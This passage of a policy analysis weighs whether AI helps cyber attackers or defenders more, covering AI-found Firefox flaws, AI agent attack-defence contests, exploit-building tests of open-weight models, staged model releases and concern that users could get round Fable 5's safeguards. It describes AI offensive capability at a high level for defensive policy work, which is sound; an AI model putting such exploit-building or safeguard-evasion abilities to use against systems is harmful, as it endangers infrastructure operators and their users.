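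Firefox 159 followed on 27 October with 167 fixes, 108 of them for high-severity flaws, according to *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi*, an article on the Turkish software site Tamindir. That figure is not comparable with earlier CVE counts. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla used to group many internally found memory flaws under a single CVE and now gives each its own.

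The April total of 423 counted individual bugs, so it is a fairer comparison. Firefox 159 came out two weeks after Firefox 158, and 167 fixes in two weeks is much closer to April's pace than to 2025's. The comparison is rough, because Mozilla may not have counted exactly the same way both times, but there is little sign that Mozilla is running out of bugs to fix.

Who reported the flaws may be more informative than how many there were. OpenAI reported 41 of the 167 and independent researchers reported 24, so outsiders found 65 flaws before Mozilla fixed them, and an attacker might have done the same. But Mozilla's own staff found 12 of the 13 sandbox escapes, which an attacker would need to get from a web page to the rest of the machine. Tamindir adds that Mozilla mentioned no attacks using any of the 167 flaws.

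A high count of flaws could still come from a finite stock. Better models may be finding flaws that earlier ones missed, or Mozilla may be scanning files it had not reached in April. But if the stock is shrinking, discoveries should eventually become rare even as the models improve and the search widens. Aldasoro and colleagues leave open whether the number of Firefox fixes will stay high or fall.

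Researchers looked for such a decline in the years before AI and had trouble finding one. Rescorla (2005), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, could not rule out that people find flaws in a given program at a constant rate over long periods. *Software Security Economics* predicted that fixes would become less frequent as returns diminished, but found no evidence of this in three software systems. These results are weaker evidence against Mozilla's view than they look, because if defenders were finding only a small percentage of the flaws, removing those would hardly have slowed later searches.

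In a model from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the effect of speeding up a testing technique depends on how quickly it runs out of new flaws to find. If it runs out quickly, speeding it up helps defenders, who can fix most or all of those flaws, perhaps before release. Speeding up a more creative technique that keeps finding flaws for a long time may just give attackers more to use and defenders more to fix. Mozilla describes Mythos Preview as reasoning through source code as an expert would, which sounds like the second kind. Mozilla's optimism therefore depends on a limit to the number of flaws that even a creative searcher can find.

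*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) discusses the more radical possibility that flaws are dense in the mathematical sense, meaning that there is always another one between any two. Suppliers only need new finds to become rare, at a cost they can afford.

Defenders could estimate how close they are to finding all the flaws in a program by comparing independent searches. If two searchers each find 100 flaws and 50 of these are the same, each has found about half of the total. The program then has about 200 flaws, including about 50 that neither searcher has found. Two AI models with similar training would probably overlap more than truly independent searchers, so this method would underestimate the number of flaws that remain.

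### New code and old machines

Garfinkel and Dafoe's basic model assumes that nobody adds flaws while the search goes on. Real suppliers add them with every release. If new code brings in $n$ flaws a month and the supplier removes a fraction $f$ of those present each month, the stock settles at

$$\text{flaws present} = \frac{n}{f}.$$

With 10 new flaws a month and 20% of the stock removed each month, the stock settles at 50 flaws. If AI raises the removal rate to 80%, it falls to 12.5. But if AI also lets the programmers write five times as much code with the same rate of error, 50 new flaws arrive each month and the stock settles at 62.5, which is worse than before anyone used AI.

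Scanning before release can undo this. If it catches 80% of the new flaws, only 10 a month get through, and the stock returns to 12.5. Mozilla said in May that it planned to scan each change as it entered the code. It also warned that AI-written software could outgrow human understanding, in which case bugs might become more complex at least as fast as discovery improves. Developers therefore have to preserve the human-readable design that supports Mozilla's optimism.

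Fixes can also fail. *Software Security Economics* found that most flaws in the three systems it studied needed only one fix, which is reassuring. But *Certifying Ghosts* cites a test in which AI agents found 18 incomplete patches, along with 34 previously unreported flaws.

The model also assumes that a flaw known to both sides is harmless, which is true only where users have installed the fix. On a machine that never receives one, the attacker can use $Np$ flaws, and the last column of the table rises without peaking. Progress in search therefore makes a neglected controller easier to attack, even though it makes a well-maintained browser safer.

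Even a browser with automatic updates has a gap in its protection. In *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps*, Thomas describes a laboratory test by researchers at Epoch AI. They had GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, build attacks from the information available when each version of Firefox came out, and compromised six versions by combining several flaws. One flaw was previously unknown, and Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159.

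Mozilla already withholds some tests that would reveal how to trigger a flaw until it has released the fix. It now plans to stagger certain fixes by layer of defence, so that an attacker who works out a flaw in the page-rendering process gets fewer clues at the same time about how to escape the sandbox.

### When AI attackers meet AI defenders

Defence involves more than finding flaws in source code, so contests in which AI agents attack and defend live machines are also useful evidence. In the 23 contests already mentioned, the defenders' lead did not hold under stricter criteria.

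The criteria matter because the defenders' lead came from comparing two different tasks, patching flaws and gaining initial access. A defender could get credit for a patch while leaving another way in or breaking the service the machine provides. If a machine has two flaws and the defender has a 54.3% chance of patching each, the patching rate in the contests, the defender fixes both only 29% of the time, close to the attackers' success rate of 28.3%. This calculation assumes that patches are independent, which real ones aren't, but it illustrates how a large lead in patching can disappear when the task is keeping intruders out.

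The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the two sides were equal, because 23 contests could easily miss a moderate advantage for either. The contests also left out the work of distributing patches, since a defender only had to patch the machine in front of it and didn't have to persuade thousands of customers to do the same.

Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who wrote *Certifying Ghosts*, works for Alias Robotics, which develops the family of tools that includes the agents in the contests. The paper uses the results to argue for continuous defence by such agents, so the company has a commercial interest in its conclusion. It also reports that a defending agent, combined with conventional protections, cut an AI attacker's success from 79% to 14% on a humanoid robot and from 75% to 8% on a robotic lawn mower. Those effects are large, but they need independent replication. They also compare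 a defended robot with an undefended one, so they don't show how much the agent added to the conventional protections.

### Removing a whole class of flaws at once

Fixing flaws one at a time may never be enough if a single remaining flaw lets an attacker in. Suppliers can instead change the software so that a certain kind of flaw cannot occur. In languages such as C and C++, programmers manage memory themselves, and a program may keep using a piece of memory after releasing it, an error called use-after-free. An attacker who puts their own data in that memory can sometimes take control. Rust prevents this error in ordinary code because its compiler rejects programs that break the language's memory rules.

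Firefox 159 gives an idea of how much this could achieve. According to Tamindir, 97 of its 167 flaws were use-after-free errors, including 77 of the 108 rated high. If Rust had prevented all of them, 70 flaws would have remained, 31 of them high-severity. Rust probably wouldn't have prevented every use-after-free error, because programmers can switch off some of its checks where they need to, and browsers generate machine code as they run, which the compiler can't check.

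Mozilla has led the adoption of Rust, but says it can't stop everything else to rewrite decades of C++. Rust also doesn't prevent many other errors, such as a program checking the wrong password. AI could reduce the work of translating old code, but the new version still has to behave like the old one, including in odd cases that other software relies on. Checking that requires good tests, which old programs often lack.

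A supplier can sometimes remove a class of flaw without rewriting the software. Researchers had repeatedly escaped Firefox's sandbox by tampering with prototypes, the templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour, in the browser's privileged process. Mozilla froze these prototypes by default instead of fixing each case. Its engineers later saw in the logs of their AI scans that the models had tried this route many times and failed. This is some of the best evidence for the defenders' case, because the change stopped attempts by a model that did not exist when Mozilla froze the prototypes.

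Formal proof offers a stronger guarantee than testing, which covers only the inputs that somebody tries. Engineers state a property in mathematical terms, for example that a program never writes outside its own memory, and prove that the code has it for every possible input. No general procedure can settle such questions for every program, but engineers can write particular programs in ways that make proof possible. The guarantee covers only the property they stated, and it holds only if their assumptions about the hardware are correct. A proof that a pump controller handles memory correctly would not stop an intruder who logs in with a stolen password and turns off the pump.

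### What carries over to infrastructure

Firefox is an unusually favourable case. Mozilla controls the code, already had systems for automated testing, and can send updates straight to its users. Since September it has released new versions more often. Mozilla says other projects may be able to reuse a harness, but each has to build the rest of the pipeline around its own code and procedures. A small company that makes control software for water pumps may have few engineers to spare, and it may have lost the tests or the people who understood the older versions.

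Aspen Digital looked for reductions in threats, vulnerabilities and consequences across all of cyberspace, and suggests that defenders may be gaining momentum, especially in software security. That fits a pattern in which defenders gain the advantage first in well-maintained products and then more widely. Infrastructure operators benefit too, because they use browsers, operating systems and cloud services like everyone else.

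Evidence from one browser doesn't show how far the defenders' advantage will spread. A rewritten or formally proven controller protects a pumping station only after the operator has bought, tested and installed it, and operators keep such equipment for decades. Much of the danger also lies outside Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, which counts only undiscovered flaws and leaves attacks that deceive people, such as phishing, for later work. Even if few undiscovered flaws remain, an attacker can still get in with a password obtained from an employee.

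## The case for limiting damage instead of preventing every break-in

Some people plan on the assumption that intruders will get in, through a new flaw or a stolen password. They argue that more break-ins need not lead to more disasters, because harm also depends on how far an intruder moves through the system, how long the outage lasts and whether people can get the service some other way.

Li and Zhu (2025) argue in *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* that absolute security is "neither achievable nor economically sustainable", so designers should build systems that keep their critical functions running during an attack and recover quickly. They write that companies in the 1990s concentrated on defending the network's perimeter, and an intruder who got past it often met little protection inside.

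### Five factors an operator can change

The harm formula used so far, $H = n \cdot p \cdot L$, puts all the damage from a successful attack into a single number, $L$. Splitting up that number shows what an operator can still do after a break-in:

$$\text{expected yearly harm} = \text{attempts} \times \text{chance of entry} \times \text{chance of spread} \times \text{loss per day} \times \text{days of outage}$$

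The chance of spread is the chance that an intruder, once inside, reaches a system the service can't run without.

A hypothetical payments company faces 100 serious break-in attempts a year, and then AI triples that number. The company responds by separating its networks, which halves the chance that a break-in spreads, and by drilling its recovery teams, which cuts an outage from six days to four.

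| Situation | Attempts a year | Chance of entry | Chance of spread | Loss per day | Days of outage | Expected yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 5% | 40% | £1 million | 6 | £12 million |
| Attempts triple | 300 | 5% | 40% | £1 million | 6 | £36 million |
| Company separates its networks | 300 | 5% | 20% | £1 million | 6 | £18 million |
| Company also recovers faster | 300 | 5% | 20% | £1 million | 4 | £12 million |

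Break-ins rise from 5 a year to 15, and outages from 2 to 3, but expected harm returns to its original level. If better models also doubled the chance of entry, harm would go back up to £24 million. The company could offset that increase by halving the loss per day, for example by arranging for shops to switch to a rival's card terminals.

Harm that stays level may still be too high. If the company's impact tolerance is two days, its outages exceeded that before and still do. The loss per day also isn't really constant. Customers can put off a purchase for an afternoon but not for a week, so avoiding the sixth day of an outage probably saves more than avoiding the first.

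AI can increase the chance that a break-in spreads as well as the number of attempts. According to CrowdStrike figures cited in *When machines attack*, criminals in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine they broke into to another. A team that needs an hour to meet and decide will often be too late. Li and Zhu would let AI agents isolate a machine on their own in routine cases and pass the decision to a person when a critical system is involved. That division matters for a payments company because an agent that wrongly disconnected the ledger would cause an outage.

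### Avoid, defend, remedy

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) offer a method for finding such measures. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI without changing which capabilities exist or who has them. They compare it to adapting to climate change, which people have to do alongside cutting emissions.

Those who favour limiting damage expect controls on AI models to become less effective as training gets cheaper. By one estimate, OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As more organisations become able to build a dangerous model, governments find it harder to watch them all. A hospital's backup generator limits the damage from a power cut just as well no matter who has the model.

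Bernardi and colleagues divide a harmful event into the use of AI, the initial harm and the wider impact, and they assign a type of measure to each. If a gang uses a model to attack the payments company, the initial harm is that payments stop, and the wider impact is that shops lose sales and wages arrive late.

1. Avoidance makes the gang less likely to try. Governments can agree to track and prosecute attackers across borders, and the company can make its staff's contact details harder to find. This lowers the number of attempts.
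2. Defence makes an attempt less likely to stop payments. The company can use AI to find and patch flaws, share warnings with other firms and require a second employee's approval for access to the ledger. This lowers the chances of entry and spread.
3. Remedy limits the impact once payments have stopped. Shops take cash or use another processor, while engineers follow a recovery plan they have already practised. This lowers the loss per day and the number of days.

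Bernardi and colleagues also count compensation as a remedy. The formula doesn't capture its benefit, because paying the shops doesn't reduce the total loss in pounds. But a £4 million loss probably does less harm spread across a million customers than it does to 50 small shops that might close.

Bernardi and colleagues offer their examples to help with brainstorming, and don't claim that any particular measure is worth its cost. They also use "resilience" more broadly than Bailey does, to mean a society's capacity to keep identifying new risks, choosing responses and checking whether those responses worked. This process can be slow. Society took decades to act on smoking after the harm became widely understood, and they warn that AI may create problems faster than institutions can deal with them.

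### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their approach to AI policy on resilience. They call AI "normal" because they think a new AI method changes society only after companies have turned it into products and organisations have adopted those products and changed how they work. Each stage can only happen so fast, so they expect the largest economic and social effects to take decades. They still think those effects could be large, and they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too.

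"AI as Normal Technology" recommends resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks. It opposes drastic measures based on the fear that nobody could control a superintelligent AI, arguing that these would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

Infrastructure operators may not have decades to prepare, because criminals can adopt new tools sooner. Slow adoption by operators would only help criminals.

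In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor explain that slow adoption supports their view of the labour market, but that their view of misuse depends on the offence-defence balance instead. Someone who thinks attackers gain more from AI than defenders therefore has reason to disagree with them about cyber attacks, even while accepting everything they say about jobs.

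Narayanan has continued to expect slow change since the 2026 models appeared. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, he said "we're not AI skeptics" but expected the effects, good and bad, to take decades. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists. Faster adoption would have mixed effects on infrastructure, since it would also bring defensive tools to operators sooner.

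### The regulators and the intelligence agencies

Financial regulators have arrived at a similar policy without taking a position on how normal AI is. *When machines attack*, a paper from the Financial Stability Institute, reviewed the responses of authorities in 11 jurisdictions. Most were reinforcing existing rules on cyber risk and recovery, and few were writing special rules for AI. The paper concludes that frontier AI "does not fundamentally change the foundations of cyber resilience", but that firms must carry out established practices much faster and more intensively. These are the researchers' own views, not those of the BIS, which publishes the institute's papers.

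Hong Kong's monetary authority told banks to strengthen their response and recovery because successful breaches may become more likely. A British industry group that the Bank of England co-chairs expects the time allowed for fixing flaws to shrink from weeks to days, and in some cases to hours. The researchers do want additions where firms use AI agents themselves, including activity logs, human approval for high-impact actions and a reliable way to stop an agent.

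On 22 June 2026, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) said in a joint statement that they expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". According to CNA's *'Five Eyes' intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber risk*, the three-page statement was light on detail and mostly repeated core advice, such as patching quickly and keeping systems off the internet unless they need to be there. Muncaster (2026), in *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats*, reports that the agencies also told organisations to assume breaches will occur and to focus on rapid containment and recovery.

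It makes sense to follow an urgent warning with familiar advice if the old measures still stop the new attacks, and some evidence suggests they do. Investigators of an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government agencies found that standard controls could have dealt with many of the flaws the attacker used.

However, doing the same work faster can eventually require changing how it is done. Earlier in June, the American agency CISA, which co-signed the statement, cut the deadline for government bodies to deal with serious flaws in their networks to three days. The water company that needs 30 days to patch its pumping stations can't get that down to three just by having its engineers work faster. It would have to invest in spare pumps or in a design that lets it patch a station while the water keeps flowing.

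### Is the threat overstated?

Several security researchers thought the reaction to Mythos Preview was overblown. Hamiel (2026), in *A Reasoned Take On Mythos For Security Leaders*, dismissed much of the talk of a "vulnerability apocalypse" as "breathless speculation and hype", but warned against complacency. Elze (2026), in *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing*, called the model "legitimately impressive" at finding bugs and useful for developing exploits, but complained that with each new development, half the industry "suddenly forgets how organizations actually get compromised".

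Suppose 10 of every 100 break-ins use a flaw that nobody knew about, and the rest use stolen passwords or flaws the victim should have patched long ago. If AI triples the first group and leaves the rest unchanged, break-ins rise from 100 to 120, which is unwelcome but far from catastrophic.

The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the other 90 stay the same, since AI also helps attackers exploit known flaws. *When machines attack* cites a 2026 Verizon report in which exploiting unpatched software had become the most common way to break in, at 31% of breaches, compared with 13% for stolen credentials. These figures support Elze's view that most break-ins are ordinary, but they also suggest that AI is speeding up one of the most common kinds.

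The number of flaws a model finds can also make the danger look greater than it is. *How India should prepare for the Mythos era*, an opinion piece in the Indian Express, describes an analysis in which the software company Red Hat found that many of the flaws Mythos uncovered affect how a program works without necessarily giving an attacker anything to exploit. Red Hat would rate many of them as low risk in its own products.

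Some critics also point out that AI companies profit from alarm about their own models. That's a fair reason to want independent tests, but it doesn't explain all the alarm. *Mythical Threats* (Lusthaus, 2026) divides the debate into "hype merchants" and sceptics, and notes that the first group includes independent people who are impressed by the technology.

Hamiel and Elze wrote in April, three months before the attack on Hugging Face. That attack makes it harder to argue that these abilities exist only in demonstrations. Separate networks and tested backups also protect against ordinary criminals, so operators have reason to adopt them even if the sceptics turn out to be right.

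### When one attack hits many operators

This formula is also misleading when applied to one operator at a time, as impact tolerances are. Suppose ten companies each have a 10% chance of an outage in a given year, and each outage lasts four days and costs £1 million a day. Their combined expected harm is £4 million a year.

Now suppose they all depend on one supplier, so that an attack stops either all ten or none. Each company still has a 10% chance of an outage. But the same few repair contractors must now serve all ten at once, and customers can't switch to a competitor. If outages last 12 days instead of four and the loss per day doubles, combined harm is

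$$0.1 \times 10 \times £2\text{ million} \times 12 = £24\text{ million}$$

a year, six times as much. None of the companies would notice this from its own records, which cover only the times when it was hit alone.

The factors can also be correlated within a single company. A failure of containment can make an outage more likely, and can also lengthen it if the intruder reaches the backups. Recovery times from a drill in which the backups survive would then be too optimistic.

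### Whether operators were doing the basics

Advice to "do the basics faster" helps only operators that already do the basics. In 2025, organisations fully fixed 26% of the flaws that CISA defines as critical, down from 38% the year before, according to Verizon figures in *When machines attack*. IBTimes UK's *Spy Agencies Say AI Cyber Threats Are Only Months Away* (2026) cites a government survey in which about 612,000 British businesses reported a breach or attack in 2025/26. It adds that few have taken up Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic security.

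Ellis (2026), in *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees*, illustrates the problem with an airport computer that still runs Windows XP because other software on it depends on technology from before 2007. Steve Blank, a technology entrepreneur, argues in The Cipher Brief's *Anthropic Mythos* (2026) that defenders are limited by how quickly their organisations can change the systems they actually use, rather than by money or access to models. He expects that many of the less prominent systems will never be patched.

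A slow operator will have more trouble with faster patching than with limiting damage, because it has to patch again for every new flaw, and more often as models find more of them. Separating the billing office's network from the pumping stations helps even against flaws that nobody has found yet, although someone has to maintain the separation. The same is true of pumps that crews can run by hand. A slow operator could therefore get more protection from a few lasting changes than from trying to match the speed of AI. It still has to make those changes, and operators that have neglected patching may neglect these too.

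An operator also can't repeat such gains forever. If attempts on the payments company triple again, it would have to cut the chance of spread to 10% and outages to under three days to keep harm from rising. A third tripling would require cutting them to 5% and under two days. At some point engineers can't rebuild a system any faster, but the formula doesn't limit the number of attempts.

People who favour resilience disagree about how much to rely on it. RAND, an American research organisation, argues that a durable strategy depends less on how developers build models than on how people deploy them and on the society around them. In *Converging Risks*, the Federation of American Scientists also wants stronger resilience, but warns that it "should not excuse preventable upstream risks". The federation would delay or restrict broad access to capabilities that favour attackers. Bernardi and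 colleagues also recommend that companies release their most advanced models in stages, to give everyone else more time to adapt.

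## The case for slowing or staging the release of AI models

AI developers can give infrastructure operators more time by staging the release of a finished model or by taking longer to build the next one. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release, which lets selected defenders use a model before everyone else. Supporters of either approach argue that resilience can keep pace with capability only if capability arrives slowly enough or reaches defenders first, because an operator may need years to replace equipment, while a new model can reach the public in a day.

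### The adaptation buffer

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner sets out the idea of the adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She is replying to people who want to keep dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, locking down the models' parameters and building in safeguards. Toner accepts that the danger is real, but expects a serious attempt at permanent control to fail and to damage freedom.

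Like Bernardi and colleagues, Toner points out that reproducing an existing ability quickly gets cheaper, even as the best models cost more to build. A government can monitor the frontier by looking for a few enormous computing clusters, but a criminal who wants to hack a power grid needs only a model that is good enough. Toner writes that such an ability often takes only a couple of years to move from a world-class cluster to a high-end gaming chip. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch everyone who owned a large plot of land.

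Toner would therefore prepare for the spread of an ability while only a few models have it, since defenders then know what attackers will soon be able to do. She suggests using that time to help infrastructure providers rework their security, to build the best models' abilities into widely used defensive software, and to plan for recovery across the economy. She says she is not a cybersecurity expert and offers these ideas as a sketch.

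The buffer can grow at either end. Keeping new models private for longer delays the end, and better forecasts bring forward the start, since operators can begin to prepare once researchers see an ability coming. An operator is ready in time if

$$\text{wait before starting} + \text{time needed to prepare} \leq \text{adaptation buffer}.$$

Suppose an ability appears in a restricted model in April and in an open-weight model in September, a buffer of five months. A bank on the access list starts immediately, needs three months and is ready in July. A water company must wait until July for its supplier's fixes, then needs four months to test and install them. It finishes in November, two months after the open-weight release, even though its supplier had early access.

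Toner doesn't promise that buffers will be long enough. Several new threats could arrive together, or infrastructure providers could prove too hard to change. Someone could also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in public hands much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

### Why a slower pace differs from a later release

Staging changes when the public gets each model, but not how fast models improve. That matters if operators have new work to do for every generation of models. Suppose a new generation arrives every four months and each one creates six months of work for an operator's security team. The table shows when the team would finish its work on each generation and when attackers would get an open-weight equivalent, if open-weight models trail by five or twelve months.

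| Generation | Leading models have it | Team is ready | Attackers have it, 5-month lag | Attackers have it, 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Month 0 | Month 6 | Month 5 | Month 12 |
| 2 | Month 4 | Month 12 | Month 9 | Month 16 |
| 3 | Month 8 | Month 18 | Month 13 | Month 20 |
| 4 | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 17 | Month 24 |
| 5 | Month 16 | Month 30 | Month 21 | Month 28 |

With the shorter lag, the team is one month late for the first generation and nine months late for the fifth. With the longer lag, it is on time for four generations, but then it also falls behind, by two more months with each generation. If developers released a generation every six months instead, the team would be at most a month late with the shorter lag and never late with the longer one.

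The weak assumption here is that each generation of models requires six months of work. That work should shrink over time, because operators have to patch again for each new model but only have to separate their networks once.

Slower development can also backfire. If the leading companies delay an ability by three months and their rivals don't, defenders get it three months later, but attackers still get it in September, when the rivals release their open-weight model. The buffer shrinks from five months to two. Slowing down works if rivals also slow down, or if they depend on copying the leaders and so are delayed too. The buffer then stays at five months, and everything happens three months later. That helps operators, who can use the extra time to test backups and practise running pumps by hand, neither of which requires a new model.

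### Staged releases in 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic began a restricted release of Mythos Preview with Project Glasswing, which let chosen organisations use the model for defence (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). According to *When machines attack*, the launch partners included Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia, and more than 50 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic later expanded the programme to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including Samsung, the payments network Swift and NATO.

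OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public and used identity checks to control riskier uses. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme places fewer restrictions on verified defenders doing authorised security work. OpenAI also offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to selected organisations that protect critical infrastructure. It said this version was meant to be more willing to help with legitimate security tasks, but not much more capable than the public one, so the staged release at first limited permissions more than capability. In June, OpenAI made the model both more permissive and more capable, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

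Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, to the public with safeguards against misuse. Selected defenders got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. In June the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person, including those living in the United States, could use either model, because of concern that people could get round Fable 5's safeguards and use it to find vulnerabilities.

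*When machines attack* says that Anthropic cut off all foreign users, but *Sovereign by necessity?*, by Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey, says that the company disabled the models for everyone because it couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones. The South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* also describes a global suspension. The government later let 100 vetted US organisations, including banks and infrastructure providers, use Mythos 5, and lifted the control altogether once Anthropic had added a safeguard against the original problem.

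In August the Chinese company Z.ai, which develops open-weight models, also staged a release. It said its GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights (the model's parameters) for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Only selected security partners could use the model in the meantime. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary limits with the registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their best hacking models. Z.ai then published the weights and cannot take them back.

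OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September. Pinsent Masons' *Frontier AI cyber risk warnings grow louder as GPT-6 Astra is released* reports that OpenAI strengthened the model's protections against harmful cyber actions and planned to subsidise defenders' access to its most advanced cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, according to the Free Press Journal.

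Developers have continued to stage releases since then. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September and to the public on 13 October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI. On 5 November OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber for selected customers, and security teams at Mozilla and Cisco were among the first users. Waiting periods vary a great deal. Google's 13 days or Z.ai's two weeks might be long enough for a software company to fix the worst flaws in its own code, but the water company would barely have started testing.

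### How far open-weight models trail

For an ability that attackers can download, the buffer is roughly the time that open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026, estimates this lag at four to seven months. AISI tested two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and counted the months between their release dates and those of earlier closed models that performed about as well.

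One part of the test had 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and cryptography. A technically minded novice could solve the easiest, while eight needed an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was released five months before V4-Pro.

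AISI also ran the models on a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier, so V4-Pro's lag on long attacks was probably more than seven months. AISI gives cyber range results less weight because it has few ranges. It also says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly because it did not tune them for the tests.

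AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. So the lag narrowed, but AISI warned that it could not predict from this result whether open-weight models would soon make the same jump as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

Other measurements from 2026 are mostly similar. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also found the model's cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, put open-weight models' lag behind the best closed models at about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus measures a model's ability by how long the tasks it can do would take a human expert, and found that this length has doubled every 5.7 months since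 2024. On those figures, the hacking tasks that open-weight models can do are about half as long as those the best closed models can do.

In the most recent cyber estimate, published by Epoch AI in October, Mantell and Stewart reported that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. It scored 160 on Epoch's cyber index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). This lag looks longer than AISI's because Epoch counted back from October, while AISI counted from each open-weight model's release. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so by AISI's method the lag would be roughly five months. The lag drops when a new open-weight model appears and then grows until the next one. Mantell and Stewart add that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

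The buffer for Mythos Preview may have lasted less than five months. Z.ai's two-week delay ended around 28 August, 143 days after Anthropic's announcement. When Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview on building exploits for the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Mythos Preview still leads on Epoch's index, 165 to 160.

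The result depends a lot on the test. In July, British and American government testers tried Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, on flaws in the same engine. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a large gap, and *Sovereign by necessity?* adds that Kimi K3 gained full control of the program on none of 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20.

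In November the evaluation company Vals reported a much smaller gap on two simulated company networks. An OpenAI model available only to approved users achieved about 81% of the objectives and an open-weight DeepSeek model 73%, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian summary of a WIRED article. The gap was wider when the attack had to cross from one company's network into another's, where the OpenAI model achieved 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model 21. Each attempt cost $2–3 with the DeepSeek model and $17–46 with the OpenAI model.

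### The dispute over slowing down

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development across the industry. If so, AI will improve more during a five-month lag than it used to, which is a reason to slow the improvement as well as lengthen the lag. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation.

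Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Evaluators may discover that a model is dangerous, but their presence doesn't slow any company down. Any slowing would have to come from the other two steps, which no company can take alone. Ahmed (2026) points out in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* that Anthropic itself released new models within days of the essay.

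President Trump said the same month that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, according to ETV Bharat, and said Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. Meta's delay shows that a company can hold back a model without an agreement, but it doesn't stop a competitor from releasing one.

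*The Perils of Pausing AI*, an opinion piece in the Washington Free Beacon, argues that a treaty did not stop the spread of nuclear weapons and will not rein in AI. This is a good argument against trying to keep a capability from attackers permanently, but a weaker one against Toner, who only wants to delay its spread. Narayanan and Kapoor make a more specific objection in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that controlling nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and was at least partly enforceable because the weapons need enriched uranium. They see no comparable bottleneck in AI.

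Others would focus on defense instead. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* argues that as open-weight models spread, adversaries' access to computing power matters less and defenders' ability to harden the systems they already use matters more. Supporters of slower or staged release also want those systems hardened, and think a delay would give defenders time to do it.

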